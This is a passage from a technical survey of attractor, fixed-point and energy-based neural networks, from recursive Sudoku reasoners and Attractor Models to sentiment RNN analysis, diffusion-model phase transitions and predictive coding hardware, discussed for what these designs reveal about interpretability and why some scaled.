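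Ren and Liu attribute the failures on simple puzzles to the training shortcut. No error signal passes between segments, so each one learns to solve a hard puzzle in one attempt. The model trains on nearly finished puzzles only when an earlier segment happens to produce one, which is uncommon until late in training. Ren and Liu then added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits revealed. This eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

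They got much larger gains by giving the model more attempts. They renamed the digits to make nine equivalent versions of each puzzle, ran ten saved copies of the model from different points in training, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted:

| Method | Hard Sudokus solved |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 55.0% |
| Easier training examples | 59.9% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% |
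| Saved copies and renamed digits | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Repairing the fixed points was worth 4.9 percentage points by itself and 11.5 on top of the other two methods.

Extra attempts help because the model sometimes settles on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu found spurious attractors alongside the correct ones. In one puzzle, a clear boundary separated the starting states drawn to the wrong answer from those drawn to the right one. They also tested a possible energy function, the number of repeated digits in every row, column and box. The wrong attractor was a shallow local minimum of this count, which rose slightly on the way to the solution before dropping to zero. They caution that it is too early to say the model minimises this function. Still, the Hopfield vocabulary of basins and spurious states describes the network rather well, although its designers never gave it an energy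 function.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs for 51 selected cases in very small models that solve 4 × 4 Sudokus. In each case, as the input gradually changes, a wrong attractor meets an unstable fixed point and vanishes.

Ren and Liu conclude that the model is "guessing" instead of reasoning. Averaged over many puzzles, its error falls smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single puzzle the error usually stays flat and then drops suddenly to zero. That rules out steady improvement of the visible answer, but the hidden state could still be improving before the answer does, so "guessing" seems a little strong.

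On mazes, by contrast, spurious attractors were rare and most failures came from instability. More attempts raised accuracy from 74.5 to 93.3 per cent.

### Stopping when the state stops moving

Later models made the fixed point part of the procedure. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) apply a shared block repeatedly until the state almost stops changing, then read off the answer. They prove that the state converges if the block is contractive, meaning every update brings any two states closer together, but they say training doesn't guarantee a contractive block. On some inputs the state circled within a small region, so they added damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its new value at each update.

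Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, examined the published Sudoku model. It solved 89 per cent of 1,000 puzzles, but none of the states where it halted was a fixed point by their standard, which allowed one more update to change the state by at most 0.1 per cent. The median change was 3.1 per cent. Their standard is much stricter than the model's own stopping rule, and they were promoting a rival design. But they also ran the model for 8,000 steps without halting, and on 75 per cent of 128 puzzles a probe still found directions in which small disturbances grew. They treat that figure as a diagnostic because they didn't confirm it with a more exact method. It still suggests that the contraction theorem describes few of these runs, although the answers are mostly right.

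*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) weakens the requirement by letting an attractor be a small region in which the state keeps moving. It then tests whether the runs that settle best also give the best answers. For the Tiny Recursive Model they often didn't, and choosing the most settled of several runs could do worse than a majority vote. Training with random starting states and added noise changed this, and choosing the most settled of 128 runs per puzzle then solved 99.8 per cent of the hard Sudokus. The paper therefore calls convergence a "learned proxy" for correctness.

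### From deep equilibrium models to Attractor Models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model borrowed its shortcut from deep equilibrium models, which do solve for a fixed point. Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced them in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019). If a network applies the same layer at every step and adds the input x each time, its state z may approach a fixed point. A deep equilibrium model solves z = f(z, x) with a root-finding algorithm instead of running the layers one by one. Implicit differentiation makes it possible to train the model without storing the solver's steps.

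In principle, weight sharing does not reduce a network's expressive power. *Deep Equilibrium Models* proves that any ordinary deep network can be rewritten as a weight-shared network of the same depth, if the new network's hidden layer is as wide as all the original layers combined. But solving for the equilibrium may not be worth the computation. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that plain weight-shared networks could beat deep equilibrium models on vision tasks in both accuracy and training time.

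Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, changed the starting point. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary Transformer, the backbone, first makes a complete prediction y₀. A smaller module T then refines it by looking for a state that satisfies

y* = T(y* + y₀)

The solver uses several previous steps to extrapolate the next one, and stops when the state barely changes or it reaches a step limit. Both y₀ and y* can be decoded directly into a prediction of the next token. The table gives perplexity on unseen text, with Parcae, a looped language model, as the second baseline:

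| Parameters | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say that their largest model outperforms a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text. Their model scores higher on the Lambada word-prediction test and on one of two collections of benchmarks. The larger Transformer scores higher on the other collection and has the better perplexity, 11.95.

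The two 770-million-parameter models also differ in depth. The Attractor Model has 37 layers, 35 of them in the backbone, while the Transformer has 18 layers of the same width. So the Attractor Model runs almost twice as many layers before its solver starts. The scaling comparison doesn't include the obvious control, which would be the same 35-layer backbone trained without a solver.

A smaller experiment supports the new starting point more directly. It compared a deep equilibrium model with an Attractor Model, each with 60 million parameters. The Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 34.05, compared with 42.18 for the deep equilibrium model, and its solver needed 8.4 steps on average instead of 14.6. The Attractor Model's solver converged on 99.7 per cent of tokens. The one-step training shortcut raised perplexity by only 0.14 here, as one would expect from the one-number example when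 the state settles. For puzzles, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad used a more accurate approximation because they considered the shortcut too crude for small models with little data.

### A settling process that disappears

During training, the backbone's first prediction moved steadily closer to the equilibrium. At 770 million parameters, switching the solver off made almost no difference, and the smaller models needed at most one solver step. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization" and present it as an advantage because the model takes less compute to run.

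If y₀ is already close to y*, the path between them contains very little of the computation, so following it shows little about how the answer forms. Most of the computation happens in 35 layers with separate weights, which are as hard to analyse as those of any other Transformer. The equation for y* still holds, but it mainly describes a module that barely changes the backbone's answer. A module that returned y₀ whatever its state would converge at once and satisfy every theorem about contraction without explaining anything about the prediction.

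The puzzle version has no separate backbone, so it still relies on the solver. With 27 million parameters, it solved 91.4 per cent of the hard Sudokus and 93.1 per cent of the mazes, compared with only 54.3 and 46.7 per cent with 7 million.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad acknowledge that nothing guarantees contraction in a trained Transformer block, though they generally observed it. They also argue that training keeps the module contractive, because the factor (I − J)⁻¹ grows without limit near the boundary and pushes the weights back. In the one-number example, the factor is 10 at a = 0.9 and 1,000 at a = 0.999. But the one-step shortcut, which they used for their two smaller language models, leaves this factor out. Even the exact factor doesn't grow if the state starts to overshoot, since it is only ½ at a = −1. The observed convergence is therefore better evidence than their argument about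 training.

### Neural differential equations

In many deep networks, each layer adds a correction to its input, turning z into z + f(z). This looks like one step of Euler's method for solving dz/dt = f(z). In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), Ricky Chen, Yulia Rubanova and colleagues proposed training the equation itself and leaving the steps to a standard solver. The user could then choose any solver that was accurate enough, and the existing mathematics of differential equations would apply to the network.

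*ResNet After All?* (Ott, Katiyar et al., 2020) changed the solver after training to test whether a network still behaved like a differential equation. If it did, a solver of equal or better accuracy should not hurt performance. But when networks had been trained with overly coarse steps, the switch made performance drop sharply, because they had learned to rely on the original solver's errors.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has to turn 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. The equation dz/dt = −2z, run for one unit of time in a single Euler step, does this perfectly, because z − 2z = −z. Starting from 1, more accurate calculations give:

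| Euler steps | Final value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| Exact solution | 0.14 |

No differential equation in one dimension can make this swap, since the exact paths would have to cross. The model works only with the solver it was trained with, so theorems about the equation don't apply to what the model computes.

Ott and colleagues also found that the problem disappears when the step size used in training is small enough, and they proposed a method that adjusts it during training. A user can check whether the equation describes the model by changing the solver and measuring the accuracy again.

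### Networks that conserve energy

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built a physical law into the architecture. Their network learns to predict the motion of objects such as springs and pendulums. It takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs one number, H, which plays the part of the total energy. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

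Along any path that a Hamiltonian network predicts, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero, so H stays constant whatever the weights are. A Hopfield network's energy, by contrast, falls. In tests on simple mechanical systems, the energy of an ordinary network's predicted motion drifted over time, while the Hamiltonian network's stayed close to the true value.

A Hamiltonian neural network is guaranteed to conserve its learned energy function, H, which matches the true energy only if training went well. The guarantee also assumes that the equations are solved exactly. For a simple spring with H = (q² + p²)/2, each Euler step of size 0.1 raises H by 1 per cent, so after 100 steps H is 2.7 times its starting value. More accurate solvers greatly reduce this error. If the real system has friction, it loses energy, but the network still conserves H.

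In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) separated the assumptions that the design combines. They found that the networks' better predictions came mostly from modelling acceleration directly and avoiding needless complexity in the choice of coordinates, rather than from conserving energy, which had seemed the obvious reason. If a designer specifies that position changes at the rate given by velocity, the network only has to learn how velocity changes. Models that kept this assumption and relaxed the others predicted energy-conserving systems at least as well as Hamiltonian networks, and did far better on systems that lose energy.

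The Hamiltonian network obeys its built-in law, but that law explains little of its success. Someone who checked only that H stayed constant would have confirmed that the network behaved as designed but misunderstood why it worked.

### What a built-in guarantee covers

A guarantee that holds for every setting of the weights can't depend on what the network has learned. Daulbaev and colleagues' Sudoku model has such a guarantee. Its state is a set of probabilities for the digits in each cell, and every update produces another such set, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures at least one fixed point, even before training. The trained model solved 95.1 per cent of the hard Sudokus, but on a few puzzles it settled into a stable wrong grid, which the theorem permits.

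More practically, the choice of state lets anyone read the model's current answer at any step. In the maze version, each cell points to the next cell on the way back to the start. The model's answer exactly matched the labelled route in 92.0 per cent of the mazes, but 99.7 per cent of its final states traced a connected route. Most of its failures were therefore valid routes that differed from the labelled one.

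Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, tried to get a stronger guarantee from a trained model. They keep every vector at length 1, so the state can't grow without limit, and before each update they pull the state part of the way towards the input. They prove that if the pull is strong enough, almost every starting state reaches a single attractor. One trained model had learned a pull of 0.47. When they raised it above 0.8, eight different starts ended in the same place on each of 32 puzzles, but the model no longer solved the puzzles.

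The experiment changed the pull without retraining, so it doesn't prove that a model with a single attractor must fail. More generally, Movahedi and colleagues caution that a map can express much less if it contracts too strongly.

Zela and colleagues measured the angle between each cell's final vector and its input in 512 Sudokus. For the given digits, the angle averaged about 52 degrees in puzzles the model solved and 65 degrees in those it got wrong, with hardly any overlap. The angle can therefore flag a likely wrong answer without the solution. This was their easiest result to interpret, though no theorem guaranteed it. Fixing the length of the vectors made the angle natural to measure, but they had to run the trained model to find out what it meant.

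## Have attractors and energies explained ordinary networks?

Researchers have also used attractors and energies to study networks that were not designed around them. These ideas have worked best on small recurrent networks, where they led to a nearly complete account of how some networks judge reviews. Researchers have also used them to predict some large-scale behaviour of diffusion models, which generate images. They have revealed less about language models, and they apply to little in an ordinary Transformer.

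### Searching for states that barely move

A recurrent network reads its input piece by piece and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that each new input changes. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method for working out what a trained network does with this state, in *Opening the Black Box* (a different work from the 2023 attention study with the same title). They write the network's motion as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the hidden state, and proceed as follows:

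1. Define q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which measures how fast the state is moving and is zero only at a fixed point.
2. Run the trained network on its task and pick some of the states it passes through.
3. Starting from each of these, adjust x to make q as small as possible. The search ends at a fixed point or at a slow point, where the state barely moves.
4. Near each such point, replace F with a linear approximation, which is a matrix.
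5. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues, one for each independent direction of motion. A small disturbance grows if the eigenvalue is positive, dies away if it is negative and persists if it is close to zero. (If the eigenvalue is a complex number, its real part decides this and its imaginary part gives the speed of an oscillation.)

One of their examples has only two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

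It has three fixed points. At (1, ½) and (−1, −½) both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so the state approaches along one direction and leaves along another. This makes the point a saddle, and it lies on the boundary between the two basins of attraction. Running the system would almost never end at a saddle, so the method searches for low values of q instead.

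Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had no obvious use. When the researchers gradually strengthened an input pulse, the network's state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed into the next memory's basin. So the fixed points show both which memories the network stores and how it switches between them.

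A network trained to average its last two inputs had only two fixed points, but it stored the two numbers on a plane of slow points. A series of linear systems, each built around one slow point, reproduced the network's responses fairly well. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

### A line that adds up evidence

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, tried the method on networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a common type with learned gates that control what the state keeps.

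Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in this network's state. The search found about 500 nearly fixed points, arranged along a curve called a line attractor. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The network's classification depended on where along the curve the state finished.

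The eigenvalues show how long each push to the network's state lasts. An LSTM updates its state once per word, and each update multiplies a push by the eigenvalue λ for its direction, so the memory lasts about 1/|ln λ| words. This was roughly 1,000 words along the line and roughly 100 in the next two directions. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end a push from the first word would keep 84 per cent of its size along the line, but only 17 per cent in a direction with a 100-word memory.

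The accuracy of this account depends on the test. For a single word, the linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent. Over a whole review, these errors accumulated, and the approximation's classifications were "much worse" than the LSTM's. But a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. This suggests that adding up evidence is enough to achieve most of the LSTM's accuracy, although the linear approximation can't replace the network it approximates.

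A network that only added up evidence would ignore word order, so it would be equivalent to a bag-of-words classifier, which sums a fixed weight for each word. On Yelp, such a classifier scored 93.4 per cent, while the best recurrent network, a gated type called a GRU, scored 95.8 per cent. The line attractor explains how the GRU adds up evidence, but not why it outperforms the classifier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged this and guessed that some undiscovered mechanism handled phrases such as "not bad".

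### What the line left out

A year later, two members of the team found the mechanism (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*). They first shuffled the words in each review. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to around that of a bag-of-words classifier, so the network was using word order.

They then took the 10,000 most common words and measured how much each one changed the network's response to the word after it. Words such as "not" and "very" had large effects. These words push the state off the line, into a region where the network responds differently to the words that follow. The state returns to the line over the next five to ten words. After "not", negative words push the state less far towards the negative end, or even push it towards the positive end.

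These excursions did not show up in the original pictures of the line attractor, which plotted the two directions with the most variation. Yet when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the excursions from the state at every step, the network handled context badly but still added up evidence normally. An account that covers 90 per cent of the variation can therefore miss something that affects the answer.

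Finally, they built what they had learned into a bag-of-words classifier by adding weights that switch on after a word like "not" and then fade, and others that adjust for the beginning and end of a review. Its accuracy rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. This is unusually good evidence for an explanation, because they tested it by using a simpler model to perform the same task.

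Their comparison also shows that similar dynamics can hide different mechanisms. Recurrent networks without gates had line attractors too, but shuffling the words made no difference to the one tested on Yelp, and "not" barely affected its response to the next word. Anyone who had found the line in both networks and stopped there would have concluded that they worked in the same way. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the ungated Yelp network in the 2019 study also had an unstable oscillation.)

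Researchers still use the method. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how it extends to more than two categories. With three categories, the attractors fill a triangle instead of a line.

### Fixed points in looped language models

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token, so its state may approach a fixed point. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. Three settled quickly: Huginn, Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

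Blayney and colleagues also classified every token in the test set for two of the models. About 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens did something other than approach a fixed point, such as circling, compared with 0.00 per cent for the converted Llama. A long system prompt raised Huginn's figure to 0.14 per cent. They advise caution about the exact numbers because they set the thresholds by eye. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite this finding as the motivation for their Attractor Models, but they leave out Ouro.

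At a fixed point, the block as a whole returns its input unchanged, but the layers inside it still change the state. Blayney and colleagues proved that each layer then has a fixed state of its own, so the model goes through the same sequence of states on every loop. They also proved that the attention patterns must settle as the states do.

They then tested whether settling matters, using small models in which one number, ρ, controls how much of the old state carries over into the next loop. The models were trained with at most 16 loops. When run for more, those with ρ = 0.25 predicted text about equally well, but those with ρ = 1 got worse. So finding a fixed point helps predict whether extra loops will make predictions worse.

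Whether a looped model settles reveals much less about what it computes. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. Ouro never settles, yet within each loop this spread changes from layer to layer much as it does in an ordinary Llama model. Huginn settles, but its pattern doesn't resemble that of any known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues also warn that looped models make reasoning harder to interpret, because it takes place in hidden states instead of written text.

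*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) says it "remains contested" whether looped models should have fixed points. The paper argues for them on the grounds that they reduce the computing resources needed to train and run the models.

An ordinary Transformer runs each of its layers only once, so it has no repeated update with fixed points to search for. The method that explained the sentiment classifiers therefore doesn't apply to most language models.

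### Diffusion models learn the slope of an energy

A diffusion model trains a network to predict random noise that has been added to real images. If p(x) is the probability of a noisy image x at a given noise level, its energy can be defined as E(x) = −ln p(x). The predicted noise, divided by the noise's standard deviation, then estimates the slope of E. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves downhill, with some randomness, while the noise level falls and the energy changes with it. The partition function doesn't affect the slope, so training doesn't require it. But Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, points out that the network isn't guaranteed to produce the exact slope of any energy function.

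For a training set of images ξ^μ and noise of variance v, the exact energy is known. Apart from its scale and a constant, it is

E(x) = −2v ln Σ e^(−|x − ξ^μ|²/2v)  (over all training images μ)

This is the energy of a dense associative memory, with the training images as the stored patterns and the noise as the temperature. Suppose there are two one-pixel training images, with values −1 and +1. When v is above 1, the energy has a single valley at 0, which matches neither image, so it is a spurious state. When v drops below 1, the valley splits into two, and each moves towards one of the training images as the noise disappears. A network that learned this energy perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so a diffusion model can create something new only because it learns the energy imperfectly.

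Pham, Krotov and others predicted from this that a diffusion model would develop spurious states when its training set became too large to memorise, as an overloaded Hopfield network does. For each of four image collections, they trained models on sets of 38 different sizes, from two images to the full collection. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. They classed a generated image as memorised if it nearly matched a training image, as spurious if it nearly matched only other generated images, and otherwise as generalised. The idea is that an attractor produces the same image repeatedly, whereas a model moving over a flat region of low energy almost never repeats an image.

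Spurious images appeared in all four collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and churches (LSUN-Church). In each, their share rose as memorisation declined, then fell as generalisation took over. The share peaked at 4,896 training images for the churches. Pham's detailed example from CIFAR-10 has 7,310 training images. Larger networks made the transition at larger training sets, as expected if each network has a capacity.

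This is a success for the theory of associative memory, since nobody had previously reported spurious states in diffusion models. The exact shares are less meaningful, because the test counts repeats. Generating twice as many images revealed more spurious ones near the peak, so some images classified as generalised were probably spurious ones that had appeared only once.

Pham also measured the curvature of the energy around each image. The energy should rise steeply in most directions around an isolated attractor, but hardly rise in many directions in a flat region. Memorised and spurious images did have more curvature than generalised ones. Among a few selected images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the memorised candidate had the most curvature and the generalised one the least, with the "possibly spurious" ones in between. The memorised and possibly spurious images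 also reappeared from four different noise patterns. These results fit the prediction, but a few selected examples can't establish how common spurious states are in a model of that size. Pham adds that none of the experiments prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

### Predicting when an image takes shape

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, used the physics of phase transitions to calculate when a diffusion model commits itself to a type of image. They measure time by how much noise there is, so generation starts at a large t and ends at t = 0. In their version, adding noise for a time t also shrinks the original image by a factor of e^(−t). Suppose the training images belong to two classes that differ mainly along one direction, in which the data have variance Λ. At time t this variance has shrunk to Λe^(−2t), while the noise has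 a variance of about 1. The classes become distinguishable when the two are equal, which gives

t_S = ½ ln Λ

Biroli and colleagues call this the speciation time. They tested it on models trained on two classes each, such as pandas and seashores. They stopped the generation at time t, made two copies of the unfinished image and let the model complete both with different random noise. If the class is still open, the copies should end in the same class half the time, and if it is settled they always should. The predictions were:

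| Training images | Λ | Predicted speciation time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.11 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.72 | 1.41 |
| LSUN | 60.52 | 2.05 |

In all five cases the rate of agreement rose from a half to one around the predicted time. When Biroli and colleagues divided t by t_S, the five curves looked very similar. They judged the match from these plots and gave no figure for the error. According to their theory, the change takes about one unit of time, which is not much shorter than the predicted times, so the change is gradual. It is still impressive that a number calculated from the training images alone predicts when the choice is made.

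They also calculated a later collapse time, at which the model commits itself to one particular training image. If the data form round clouds with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, and there are n training images, it is

t_C = ½ ln(1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1))

For 2,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels (d = 3,072) and σ = 1, t_C is about 2.7. Delaying the collapse until t = 0.1 would take roughly 10^1,139 images. The distribution of real images is far from a round cloud, so Biroli and colleagues used a more general formula based on entropy, and again reported close agreement with trained models. But they had to limit the training sets to 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet, because with more images the network could no longer represent the exact slope. The collapse theory is therefore most accurate for models that memorise. Useful models avoid the collapse by learning a smoother slope,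 and Biroli and colleagues call understanding this "a key open challenge". *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases in models that handle discrete data.

### Which senses of transparency do these tools provide?

None of these tools provides guarantees about a trained network's dynamics. Researchers have to search for fixed points and can miss some. Blayney and colleagues' proofs show what follows if a model settles, but can't show that it will.

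The tools work better for aggregate laws, and the best example is the formula for the speciation time. But that formula should hold for any network that learns the slope well, whatever its architecture, so it can't explain how a particular network distinguishes a panda from a seashore.

Attractors and energies don't make parameters readable either. Fixed-point analysis gives meanings such as "more positive" or "negated" to directions in the hidden state, not to individual weights. The improved bag-of-words classifier has readable weights, but they belong to a substitute for the GRU, not to the GRU itself.

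The outputs of the sentiment classifiers come closest to being explained. For a given review, researchers can list how far each word moved the state along the line attractor and which words changed the effect of others, then check the list by deleting a word. In a diffusion model, they can trace a memorised image to the training image it copies. A new image has no such source, and its energy shows only that it lies in a region to which the model assigns high probability.

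## Why did some of these designs scale and others not?

Transformers and diffusion models run at commercial scale, while most networks that have to settle into a resting state are still small. One explanation is that the properties that make a network easy to analyse also slow it down or limit what it can learn. Another is that these networks suit hardware that settles physically, and fell behind because researchers had to simulate them on graphics processors (GPUs). Both explanations are partly right, but the designs that scaled can also be trained without waiting for the network to settle.

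### What settling costs

A network that makes each prediction by taking T steps down an energy function needs about 2T passes through its layers, while an ordinary feedforward network needs one. Each step takes at least one pass up to compute the energy and one back down to compute its slope. Symmetric connections make the extra passes hard to avoid. As *Lock-in EP* (2026) explains, they let influences travel both forwards and backwards across the whole network, so one pass can't find the network's state.

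Training adds to the cost. In 2017 Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation, which trains a network by comparing its resting states. A common version works like this:

1. Fix the input and let the network settle.
2. Add βC to the energy, where C is the error of the output and β is a small number, and let the network settle again. This nudges the output towards the right answer.
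3. Go back to the first resting state and repeat with −βC, which nudges the output away from the right answer.
4. Change each weight θ in proportion to −(1/2β) times the difference in ∂E/∂θ between the two nudged states.

In a Hopfield network, ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ is −sᵢsⱼ, so each weight changes according to how the product of its two units' values differs between the nudged states. This rule resembles the Boltzmann machine's, and it also needs only information about those two units.

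For small β, the rule approximates the change that would reduce the error fastest. For example, a single unit with energy ½s² − ws settles at s = w. If w is 0.5, the target is 1 and C is ½(s − 1)², this change is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the nudged states are 0.545 and 0.444, and the rule gives 0.505.

*Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, 2025) used this method on a Hopfield network with 13 layers of weights. Each training update ran 120 steps without a nudge and 50 with each of two nudges. Every step uses each weight once in each direction, which requires about as much computation as two ordinary passes, so one update takes roughly 440 passes, compared with about three for backpropagation on a feedforward network. Better software could narrow the gap in running time, because the GPU spent a considerable part of the 30-hour training run starting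 operations and synchronising with the main processor.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain. Each layer of the network predicts the state of the next, and the energy adds up the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ |hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)|²

Here hₖ is the state of layer k, and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the layer below's prediction of that state. Training pulls the output toward the correct answer, the other layers adjust to reduce the prediction errors, and each weight then changes based on the error next to it.

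When a trained predictive coding network is in use, no target constrains its output. The network can then make every error zero by setting each layer to the value predicted for it, which is what an ordinary forward pass does. It is therefore a feedforward network and loses no expressive power. But once it settles, its energy is zero for every input, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the energy can't help anyone judge or explain an answer.

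Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined the two methods. They trained on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a scale that neither method had reached before. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, trained a deeper predictive coding network on the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The main results are:

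| Study | Network | Task | Accuracy | With backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E P and Srinivasan | 13-layer Hopfield network | CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 93.78% |
| E P and Srinivasan | 13-layer Hopfield network | CIFAR-100 | 71.05% | 75.12% |
| Goemaere and colleagues | 18-layer predictive coding network | CIFAR-10 | 92.17% | 92.36% |
| Goemaere and colleagues | 18-layer predictive coding network | CIFAR-100 | 68.52% | 69.94% |
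| Kerjan and colleagues | 10-layer predictive coding network | ImageNet (right class among five guesses) | 86.77% | 87.80% |

The Hopfield network is the only one in the table that still has to settle when it makes a prediction, and it has the largest gap, on CIFAR-100. Symmetric weights may have caused this gap, but the comparison isn't exact because the feedforward network used a form of normalisation that the Hopfield network lacked. Without it, the feedforward network reached only 89 per cent on CIFAR-10.

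The ImageNet result is close to backpropagation's, but by an old standard, since AlexNet scored 84.7 per cent in 2012. Training also took 18 days on one GPU, 12 times as long as the 36 hours for backpropagation. Counting passes gives about the same ratio. Kerjan and colleagues used one pass for the first resting state and ten iterations for each of the two nudges. At two passes per iteration, plus two for the weight changes, that makes 43 passes, about 14 times backpropagation's three.

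Plots of the total energy in the largest network trained with equilibrium propagation show that it didn't fall while the nudged network settled. It often ended higher than it began, so the resting state may not be a minimum. Equilibrium propagation still works, because it only needs a point where the slope of the energy is zero. But the network doesn't show the steady descent that made energy functions attractive to begin with.

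Deeper networks need more computation to settle. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, though only on small pictures of handwritten digits (about 98 per cent accuracy) and clothing (about 89 per cent). It used as many settling steps as hidden layers, so doubling the depth doubles both the number of steps and the computation in each one, which quadruples the total.

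### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware rather than because it is better. Goemaere and colleagues think predictive coding is a prime example, and their experiments are good evidence that hardware matters.

In the standard form of predictive coding, an error signal starts at the output and moves down one layer per step. Each step passes on only a fraction of it, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the signal shrinks to a hundred-millionth of its size after eight layers, so small that adding it to a number near 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic leaves the number unchanged. The lower layers may therefore learn nothing, even though the network appears to have settled.

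Goemaere and colleagues rewrote the same energy with the errors as its variables instead of the states, so the signal reaches every layer at once. On a 20-layer test network, this version reached the same resting state more than 100 times faster. On the 18-layer network in the table, the standard form reached only 53.74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Goemaere and colleagues took that figure from an earlier benchmark because their own runs were unstable. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) also found that standard predictive coding lost accuracy as layers were added, and largely prevented this with different changes to the updates.

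But the faster version gives up the local updates that would suit an analog circuit. It sends signals through the network with the same automatic differentiation that backpropagation uses, so on a GPU it can't take less compute than backpropagation. In their experiments, the best settings also consistently made predictive coding approximate backpropagation, which they admit leaves "little appeal to hardware developers".

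Innocenti and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a physical network would settle almost instantly however deep it is, as some researchers expect. As a predictive coding network gets deeper or wider, its energy comes to resemble a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor, where settling is slow. For example, in the energy ½(x² + 0.001y²), the steep x direction limits the size of a stable step to less than 2. With a step size of 1, each step shortens the remaining distance in y by only 0.1 per cent, so covering 99 per cent of it takes about 4,600 steps. A circuit has no step size, but it would also settle 1,000 times more slowly along the floor than down the sides. Innocenti and colleagues therefore say this problem is arguably independent of the hardware. Their own method trains deep networks without solving it.

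### Analog and probabilistic chips

Engineers reported a Hopfield-style memory chip with several hundred neurons as early as 1986, and Hopfield argued in 1989 that analog neural hardware could be more efficient than digital. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (Bacvanski, You and colleagues, 2025), which Hopfield co-wrote, proposes a circuit in which each weight is a resistor between two neurons and each neuron's state is a voltage. A resistor conducts current equally in both directions, so the weights are automatically symmetric.

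The time the circuit takes to settle arguably doesn't depend on the size of the network. The energy it has to lose grows in proportion to the number of visible neurons, but so does the rate of loss, since all the neurons change at once. The settling time is therefore set by the circuit's components. This is an advantage over a single processor that updates the neurons one at a time, but it requires a separate resistor for every weight. A billion-weight model would need a billion resistors, and the circuit's area would grow with the number of weights.

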